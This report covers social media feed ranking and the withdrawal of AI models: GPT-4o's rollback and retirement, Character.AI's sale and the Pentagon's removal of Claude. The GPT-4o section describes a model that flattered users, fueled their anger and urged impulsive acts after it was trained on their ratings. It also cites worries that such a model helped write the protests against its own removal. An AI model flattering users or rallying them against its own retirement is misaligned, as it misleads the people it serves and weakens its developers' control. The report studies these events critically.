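Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes the steps. The platform first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that this user will like it, comment on it or share it, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. The program multiplies each chance by a weight, which is the number of points the company has given that action, and adds up the results:

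score = (weight × chance of a like) + (weight × chance of a comment) + ...

The highest score goes to the top, after some adjustments to stop one person or topic from filling the screen.

In early 2018 Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. Suppose one friend posts a holiday photo and another shares an article attacking a politician.

| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Article: chance | Article: points |
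|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Score | | | 0.90 | | 1.65 |

The article comes first, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo. A furious comment earns as many points as a friendly one. If *w* is the weight of a comment, the photo scores 0.60 + 0.01*w* and the article 0.45 + 0.04*w*, so lowering that one number below 5 would put the photo first.

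Video platforms give more weight to viewing time. YouTube ranks videos largely by how long it expects the user to watch. A video that one viewer in five will watch for ten minutes has an expected viewing time of two minutes, so it beats a one-minute clip that everybody finishes.

### The change of 2018

Facebook moved away from chronological order gradually. By 2010 it was using a formula, EdgeRank, that multiplied two numbers, one for how close the user was to the person posting and one for the type of post, and reduced the result as the post aged. New posts tended to come first, but an older one from a close friend could rank above them. Machine learning later replaced most of these hand-set values. Twitter (now X) showed posts in almost purely chronological order until 2016.

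In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the feed. Fortune (2018) reported that product teams would shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

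The company also had a less public motive, which came out in 2021 when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and managers feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how staff chose the new weights in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used earlier experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received more likes or comments. A reshare without text was worth 5 points, an RSVP to an event 15, and a message or a reshare with text 30. The program halved the points if the two people's only connection was a shared group, and multiplied them by 0.3 if they were strangers.

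The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* dates the weight for emoji reactions, which included an angry face, to 2017. As with leaded gasoline, some people suspected a problem early. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that an employee questioned the weight, staff working on harmful content worried about amplifying anger, and managers had a mixed record of responding.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found in the documents that the 2018 change had done what managers wanted. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But it also rewarded posts that started arguments. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while posts about self-care and animals struggled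 to reach people. A political party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These documents are good evidence that publishers and parties thought the weights rewarded anger and wrote their posts accordingly, but weaker evidence of how much angrier Facebook's users became. Parties that campaign negatively have a reason to blame someone else, and nobody could rerun 2018 with the old weights. One research firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in fifteen months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed.

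### Why the goal outlasted the weights

Facebook changed its ranking weights often, sometimes in opposite directions. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting civic and health posts that were likely to draw comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. That year it also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 points and planned to cut the angry emoji from 1.5 to zero. In 2021 it began to reduce political content, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents the decline in news visibility that followed. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that political posts would return. Throughout these changes, Facebook kept ranking posts by predicted engagement and was reluctant to accept any fix that reduced engagement.

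The clearest evidence of this reluctance is from April 2020, when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing the reshare boost from all posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it involved a "material tradeoff" with the interaction score. In early 2021 staff trained a model to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world", and demoted those posts. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. By contrast, Facebook did set the angry emoji's weight to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

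**Advertising** does not fully explain why Facebook kept ranking, although it brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), these users interacted less and hid 50% more posts, but they brought in more money because they scrolled further in search of something interesting and saw more ads. Dropping ranking would therefore have raised ad sales in the short term, but Facebook's managers presumably expected frustrated users to leave eventually, which a short test cannot show. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) reports that Facebook's researchers also concluded that users were better off with ranking.

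Publishers had adapted to the feed, as refiners and carmakers had adapted to lead, but they could not stop Facebook from changing it. Facebook warned them that they would probably lose traffic and made the change anyway. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% compared with the previous six months, Breitbart's by 46% and that of Topix, a site for local forums, by 53%. TechRadar's *Facebook admits Explore Feed was a terrible idea* reports that the lifestyle site Little Things blamed the change when it closed. Publishers' adaptation mattered mainly because it made fixes less reliable. When Facebook cut the weight of reshares in 2020, it left the weight of comments high. Narayanan thinks this probably helped publishers who posted whatever would start an argument, though he adds that nobody outside the company can be sure.

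Competition between platforms explains more. A company that gives up engagement risks losing users to its rivals if they don't do the same, and TikTok's success with an almost entirely algorithmic feed pushed Instagram and Facebook in the same direction. But Facebook began ranking posts years before TikTok existed, so competition from TikTok can't be the reason it started.

Users' habits played a part too. Facebook tested two separate feeds in six countries, including Bolivia and Sri Lanka, with one for friends and family and the other for publishers and celebrities. It ended the test in March 2018 because people did not want two feeds, according to *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* (Vanian, 2018). But users do not like everything about ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an experiment on Twitter, found that people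 did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked for them.

The way platforms test changes also favors the existing goal. They usually give a new version to a random group of users and compare them with everybody else. This comparison reveals lost engagement within days, but it can miss wider harm. If a ranking formula makes politicians nastier, both groups read the same nasty politicians, so the comparison shows no difference. Narayanan points out that such experiments cannot detect harm to society as a whole, even if they run for years, because they rely on the assumption that what happens to one user does not affect the others.

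This and the fear of losing users seem to best explain the pattern. Managers could measure the loss from each proposed fix, but nobody could quantify the benefit. Changing the code was easy, so the main obstacle to control was the engagement Facebook expected to lose.

### Why unhappy users stay

Dissatisfied customers may not be able to force a better product by leaving, and *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that a dollar amount would later be drawn at random and paid to anyone who had been willing to accept it.

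TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts while everyone else stayed on. They wanted only $39 if the experimenters were also asking the other participants at their university to leave. If all the participants, themselves included, were certain to leave together, the average user would *pay* $24 for that to happen. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the first two cases and would pay $6 in the third.

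People can use an app every day and still wish it didn't exist. If a month with no TikTok on campus is worth zero to the average user, a month on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24, and a month off it while everyone else stays is worth $55 less, or −$79. The average user is therefore better off staying than leaving alone, but would be better off still if no one on campus had TikTok, which no individual can choose. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. Here each new user also makes life worse for the people who stay out, and when the researchers included students who did not use TikTok, the average payment to remove it rose from $24 to $43.

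The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, compared with 60% of TikTok users. But when the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes and only 33% of TikTok users did. Many TikTok users probably just wanted a break, since three fifths would pay to be rid of it for a month but only a third wanted it gone forever. The participants were also college students, and they could still reach friends elsewhere on other apps. Even so, the gap between leaving alone and leaving together is large, and only 5% wanted a world without a maps app, which the researchers included for comparison.

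Users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist most often said they did so for fear of missing out, which 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok named as their main motive. If that is right, a company can learn little from heavy use about whether its feed is any good.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The largest tests of feed ranking took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave academics access to its data and users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users on each platform to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil language, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge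 and their feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

Two other experiments from the same project had similar results. Fortune (2023) reports that when researchers removed reshared posts, people saw far less news from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a test in which researchers showed 23,377 users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on any of the eight attitudes they measured, including belief in false claims.

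Defenders of the platforms reasonably cite these studies, which were large and carefully designed, but the studies have limits. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had put emergency measures into its ranking around the election, so the comparison feed was cleaner than usual. A three-month test may also come too late to change people who have spent years on a ranked feed. And it cannot capture how ranking affects the people who write the posts, a limitation that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* stresses. Polish parties, for example, would not have softened their campaigns because a small share of Americans got a different feed.

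Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested whether ranking might already have done lasting harm. In 2023 X let users choose between a default ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through a polling company, asked which feed they already used, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. Some people therefore turned ranking on, others turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. The main sample was 4,965 people.

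| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | no effect | no effect |

The figures are small because they are in standard deviations. Of the people who turned ranking on, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%.

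Turning ranking on and turning it off had unequal effects. If turning it off reversed the effect of turning it on, the second column should show about −0.12 for political views. It shows +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The group that turned ranking off was also about three times as large as the other group, which made an effect easier to detect.

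The researchers attribute this to ranking's effect on whom people followed. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from news organizations than a chronological feed did, and people who turned it on were more likely to follow conservative accounts. The algorithm was easy to turn off, but doing so would not have undone those follows, so the accounts would have kept appearing in a chronological feed. By the end, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

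The finding may also reflect who had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They made up only 24% of participants, and were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample for such differences and got the same result, but people who seek out an unusual setting may also differ in ways that no survey measured. The study is good evidence that X's ranking changed some users' opinions in 2023, but weaker evidence that Facebook's did in 2020, since the companies have different owners and algorithms.

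A feed can be ranked without these effects. Researchers can now test their own rankings without a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes a browser extension that captures the feed, reorders or edits the posts, and displays the result. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used this method on X with 1,256 volunteers for ten days before the 2024 US election. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Users who saw fewer of these posts ended up about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more ended up about two points colder.

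*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative rankings in a large field experiment. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth added news. The experiment found that such rankings could reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement, the concern that had stopped the broader fixes at Facebook. Some fixes may still reduce engagement, as Facebook's test with the "bad for the world" model did.

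Whether ranking harms society remains in dispute. Experiments have shown that it changes what people see and how long they stay. They have also found small shifts in political opinions and, when researchers deliberately altered the ranking, in feelings toward opponents. No experiment has measured the effect on a whole country. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) is an attempt to get closer. It analyzed an online debate as a system and found that a chronological feed would make the debate less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already followed. Leaving a platform altogether has mixed effects, according to the field experiment *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*.

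### Rules for feeds

Since August 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of each feed that works without profiling the user. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* reports that Meta responded by extending its chronological option to short videos and stories. TikTok offered a feed of videos that are popular locally and around the world, which is still ranked but not personalized.

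Offering a chronological feed does little if the platform makes it hard to keep. Facebook had offered one before the law, but Pixel Envy's *Defaults Matter* reports that the option was deep in a menu and that the app switched back to the ranked feed whenever the user reopened it. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users' choice of feed persist.

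The experiments suggest that the European rule gives users a choice many of them value, but there is little reason to expect it to calm politics. On X, where the chronological feed was one tap away, about a quarter of the American participants used it. On Facebook and Instagram, people who moved to such a feed spent less time on the platform but saw more untrustworthy content and kept the same opinions. The rule also leaves the default unchanged, though the European Commission has since turned to that too. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and its recommendation system, breached the same law.

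In the United States, control has come mainly through the courts. A federal law known as Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects editorial choices. Plaintiffs therefore argue that the feed is a faultily designed product, regardless of what the posts say. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a guide for judges from a Harvard public health program, supports this distinction between design and content and calls such systems "product designs built to maximize time and advertising revenue". R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, by contrast, warns that rules on how platforms arrange posts invite the government to control what people read. The distinction between design and content is clearer for endless scrolling than for ranking, because a formula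 for ordering posts is hard to separate from a judgment about what they say.

The first of these cases to reach a jury was brought by a young woman in Los Angeles who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. In the same week a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety on its platforms. The Los Angeles award is less than Facebook earned in an hour in 2020, but thousands of similar claims are pending. Damages give a company a cost to weigh against engagement, something Stepanov's team could not do in 2020. They do not by themselves oblige the company to redesign anything, and a verdict on one person's injuries does not establish how much harm feeds do on average.

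Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. That number doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms, because many had several accounts, some opened new ones, and anyone can watch YouTube without logging in.

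Of these measures, Australia's comes closest to the one students would pay for, since it applies to everyone in a class at once. A child misses less by being off an app if most of their friends are off it too. But this also makes the law sensitive to evasion, because a few popular classmates who stay on the app can bring back the pressure to join. The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied were all 18 or over, and fourteen-year-olds may mind being left out much more or much less.

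## GPT-4o: a model its users did not want withdrawn

In August 2025, users of ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, protested after the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer AI model. Most of them had been talking to GPT-4o since May 2024, and some had become attached to it. Many of the students in the TikTok study, by contrast, would have paid to see the app disappear from campus. GPT-4o was a hosted model, so OpenAI could withdraw it without rebuilding a refinery or a reactor, but users' attachment to it was an obstacle.

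### The rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had shown four months earlier how fast it could change the model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fueled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

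The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write many responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total score that comes from users' ratings, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* is above one third, even though the main signal alone favors the honest one.

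Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the updated model was slightly off. But it did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers, much as Facebook's managers trusted engagement. Unlike Facebook, it then reversed a change that had done well in user ratings. This was probably easier because the update was only a few days old, so hardly anyone had come to rely on it. OpenAI also said it had learned from the episode how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

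### Removed, restored and retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Software companies usually announce such removals well in advance, but Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI had not. Thousands of people posted complaints and petitions within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

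Altman relented the next day, and by August 12 all paying customers had GPT-4o back. VentureBeat reported that he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which he called the sudden removal a mistake and said that people's attachment to particular AI models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

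Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users fifteen days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. It had since given the newer models more personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company said that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people used.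 Business and education customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

The 0.1% figure makes the attachment look rarer than it was, because after August 2025 only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. 0.1% could also be a lot of people. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any given day.

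OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits over the model in its announcement. Small (2026), in *Entrepreneur*, says OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because several wrongful-death suits named it. The suits would have given OpenAI a strong motive, but Small does not establish that they were decisive. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model.

### What the protesters wrote

Two researchers have studied the posts on X with the protest's hashtag, #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first nine days, and Wu followed the protest for eight months.

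| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August 6 to 14, 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, all in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Who classified the posts | Two human coders | GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model |
| Emotional attachment | 27% of posts | 37% of posts that gave a reason |
| Practical dependence | 13% of posts (work) | 11% of posts that gave a reason (work, study, daily life, shared history) |

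In both studies, attachment came up at least twice as often as practical dependence. But the two were hard to separate, since 93 of the 192 posts in Lai's sample that described relying on GPT-4o for work also expressed attachment. One user called the model "my partner in my creative business" and described losing it without notice as a huge blow to that business.

Among posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 31% praised its conversational style or the quality of its answers, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% argued that nothing else was an adequate substitute. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and answer for its decisions, 42% called for access to GPT-4o, and about 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

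Lai thinks having no choice turned private disappointment into collective protest. Of the posts that described the change with words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of losing a choice. This fits what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist when somebody takes a freedom away. Only 31 posts used words like "forced", so Lai treats the result as suggestive.

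These percentages are shares of posts rather than of people. A few hundred people wrote all the posts in Lai's sample, and the accounts in Wu's posted about ten times each on average. Wu's classifications are also provisional, since a human has so far checked only a sample of 200 posts, and only how their reasons were classified. The most important limitation is that people who use a hashtag like #keep4o already want the model kept. The studies are good evidence of what the protesters valued, but they cannot show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

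### The model, its manner or the habit

Some users were attached to GPT-4o itself. One, who had named a chatbot persona Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." But OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in its first year without changing its name. On February 17, 2026, OpenAI removed the version that ChatGPT users knew from its API, the service that lets programmers build a model into their own software, but left an earlier version from November 2024 available there. So people who said they wanted GPT-4o seem to have meant a particular version of it, or a manner that had survived several versions.

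OpenAI assumed that users mostly wanted GPT-4o's manner, so it offered them settings for warmth. The drop to 0.1% suggests that this satisfied most people, or that most had never minded. This is weak evidence because people tend to accept whatever model an app gives them, and many users could no longer choose GPT-4o. The settings clearly did not satisfy everyone, since the protest peaked in February 2026, after they had arrived, and a small group found no available substitute that did the same job.

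The habit of talking to a chatbot was probably much more entrenched than either GPT-4o or its conversational style. OpenAI's announcement describes users moving from one of its models to another. Even among the protesters, only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives such as a rival service. Lai suggests that this was because many of them could not imagine their companion existing outside ChatGPT. Retiring GPT-4o did not test the habit, because users could still talk to another model in ChatGPT.

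The February protest was larger than the August one, which had succeeded within a day, but it failed. In August OpenAI had taken a working tool from paying customers overnight and offered them an untried replacement. By February it had revised the replacement twice and given notice, and few customers still used the old model. Posting declined gradually through March, when Wu's data end. Both studies recorded distress, but neither followed the people who wrote the posts, so they can't show whether it lasted.

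### Should a company withdraw a model people depend on?

One argument against withdrawing GPT-4o abruptly is that some users relied on it for emotional support. One user in Lai's sample wrote that it was a comfort whenever they felt down or depressed, and another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Willison understood why ChatGPT should be more careful with personal questions, but thought that losing such help without warning could be a "sudden and unpleasant loss". Earlier research found that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users described the end of their chatbot as a death, and others tried to recreate it on another service. Lai argues that a company that cultivates companions has obligations when it ends them, and suggests archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new one.

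Others saw the attachment as a reason to withdraw the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in August 2025 that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me". Roon added, in posts reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the private messages asking for its return. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

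The messages prove less than roon implied, because someone who drafts everything with a chatbot will draft a complaint with it too. It is also somewhat unfair to treat a protest as a symptom, since the users' testimony then counts against them whatever they write. But the worry has a sound basis. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and a single update in April made it flatter them. When a company trains a product to be liked, its popularity is poor evidence that it is good for people. Better evidence would be how users fare while they have the model and after they lose it.

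The two views conflict less than they seem to. A doctor who wants a patient off a sedative will usually lower the dose over weeks, because dependence is a reason both to stop and to stop slowly. On this reasoning, OpenAI handled the August removal badly even if it was right to withdraw GPT-4o, and the fifteen days' notice in February was better but still short. Notice doesn't prevent grief, though. Anthropic, a rival developer, cut off three of its Claude 3 models two months after announcing their retirement, and about 200 people still came to a mock funeral in San Francisco, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A slow withdrawal also risks harm if the lawsuits' claims about the model are true, because vulnerable people go on using it in the meantime.

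A few protesters asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, which would have let them keep the model permanently because nobody could then have withdrawn it.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A chatbot can also disappear because its owner runs out of money. Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create characters and talk with them, often for months. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and early in 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. On October 12, 2026, it announced that it had filed for bankruptcy to sell itself. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service would stay up during the sale but the company would wind it down if no buyer offered to keep it running.

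Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the first bidder for the app and its users' data, offered $10 million the day after it was incorporated. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid, which was a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors.

By then 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, had objected to the sale. The data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), they complained that the plan did not require a buyer to honor the existing privacy policy, give users a way to delete their data before the transfer, or stop the buyer from reselling it. The company had told users in October that they could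 delete their accounts or export their data, but that protects only people who hear about the sale and act in time.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. An affiliate of Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, partly for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not move.

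Returning users would therefore most hate to lose their chats, which are also what the attorneys general most want to protect. Erasing the chats would let users keep the app but lose the history that made a character theirs, while transferring them would give a new owner millions of intimate conversations that people had with a different company. The company could respect both concerns by asking each user first, though people who had stopped using the app might never see the question. A bankruptcy court in Delaware is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.

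## Claude at the Pentagon: removing a model from an organisation

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all US federal agencies to stop using products made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and the removal took about seven. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and its users had to adapt, but in this case the customer wanted the model removed. The Pentagon had classified networks, a long chain of contractors and, by March, a conflict with Iran to fight.

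### How Claude came into use

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of the public information about this comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Anthropic received clearance for classified projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

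The best-known of these products is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven uses large amounts of classified data to help the military find and prioritise targets. Capital Brief reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and remained a key part of the campaign in Iran after Trump's order. Military staff also used Claude to search large datasets and write software, but the full list of uses is secret.

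Once Anthropic had handed over Claude Gov, it could not change the model, switch it off or see what the military typed into it, so it could not have withdrawn Claude overnight as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Anthropic could improve the model only by supplying a whole new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving. The Pentagon therefore already had a procedure for replacing one model with another, though it had presumably used this mostly to replace one version of Claude with the next.

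The Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude on classified networks. Briefly's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, which reproduces an article from the news site Defense One, describes Claude as one of two large generative models available there and the only one at the cutting edge. Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when he pointed out how much they might depend on one supplier.

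### The dispute and the courts

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. The Pentagon later argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own policy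 views into a future version of the model.

Neither side thought Claude was a poor product. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that it had "exquisite capabilities", and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

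Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing them, and that the record contained no explanation of how the company could sabotage a model it could not reach. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgment that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

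Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November.

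The litigation probably did little to slow the removal, because Lin's orders left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as any customer may. The courts were deciding whether the government could label Anthropic a security risk and make contractors drop it too.

### Seven months

Many civilian agencies cut Claude off within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and Treasury staff had lost it by the end of the following week. These dates show how quickly an office can switch a model off, but not how quickly it can replace it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, but was still telling employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. The court record contains one clear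 case of replacement, in which a company serving the Food and Drug Administration moved from Claude to a competitor's model.

The military expected to need much longer. Defense One (2026), Air Force Times (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported these estimates, which Trump's deadline falls between:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
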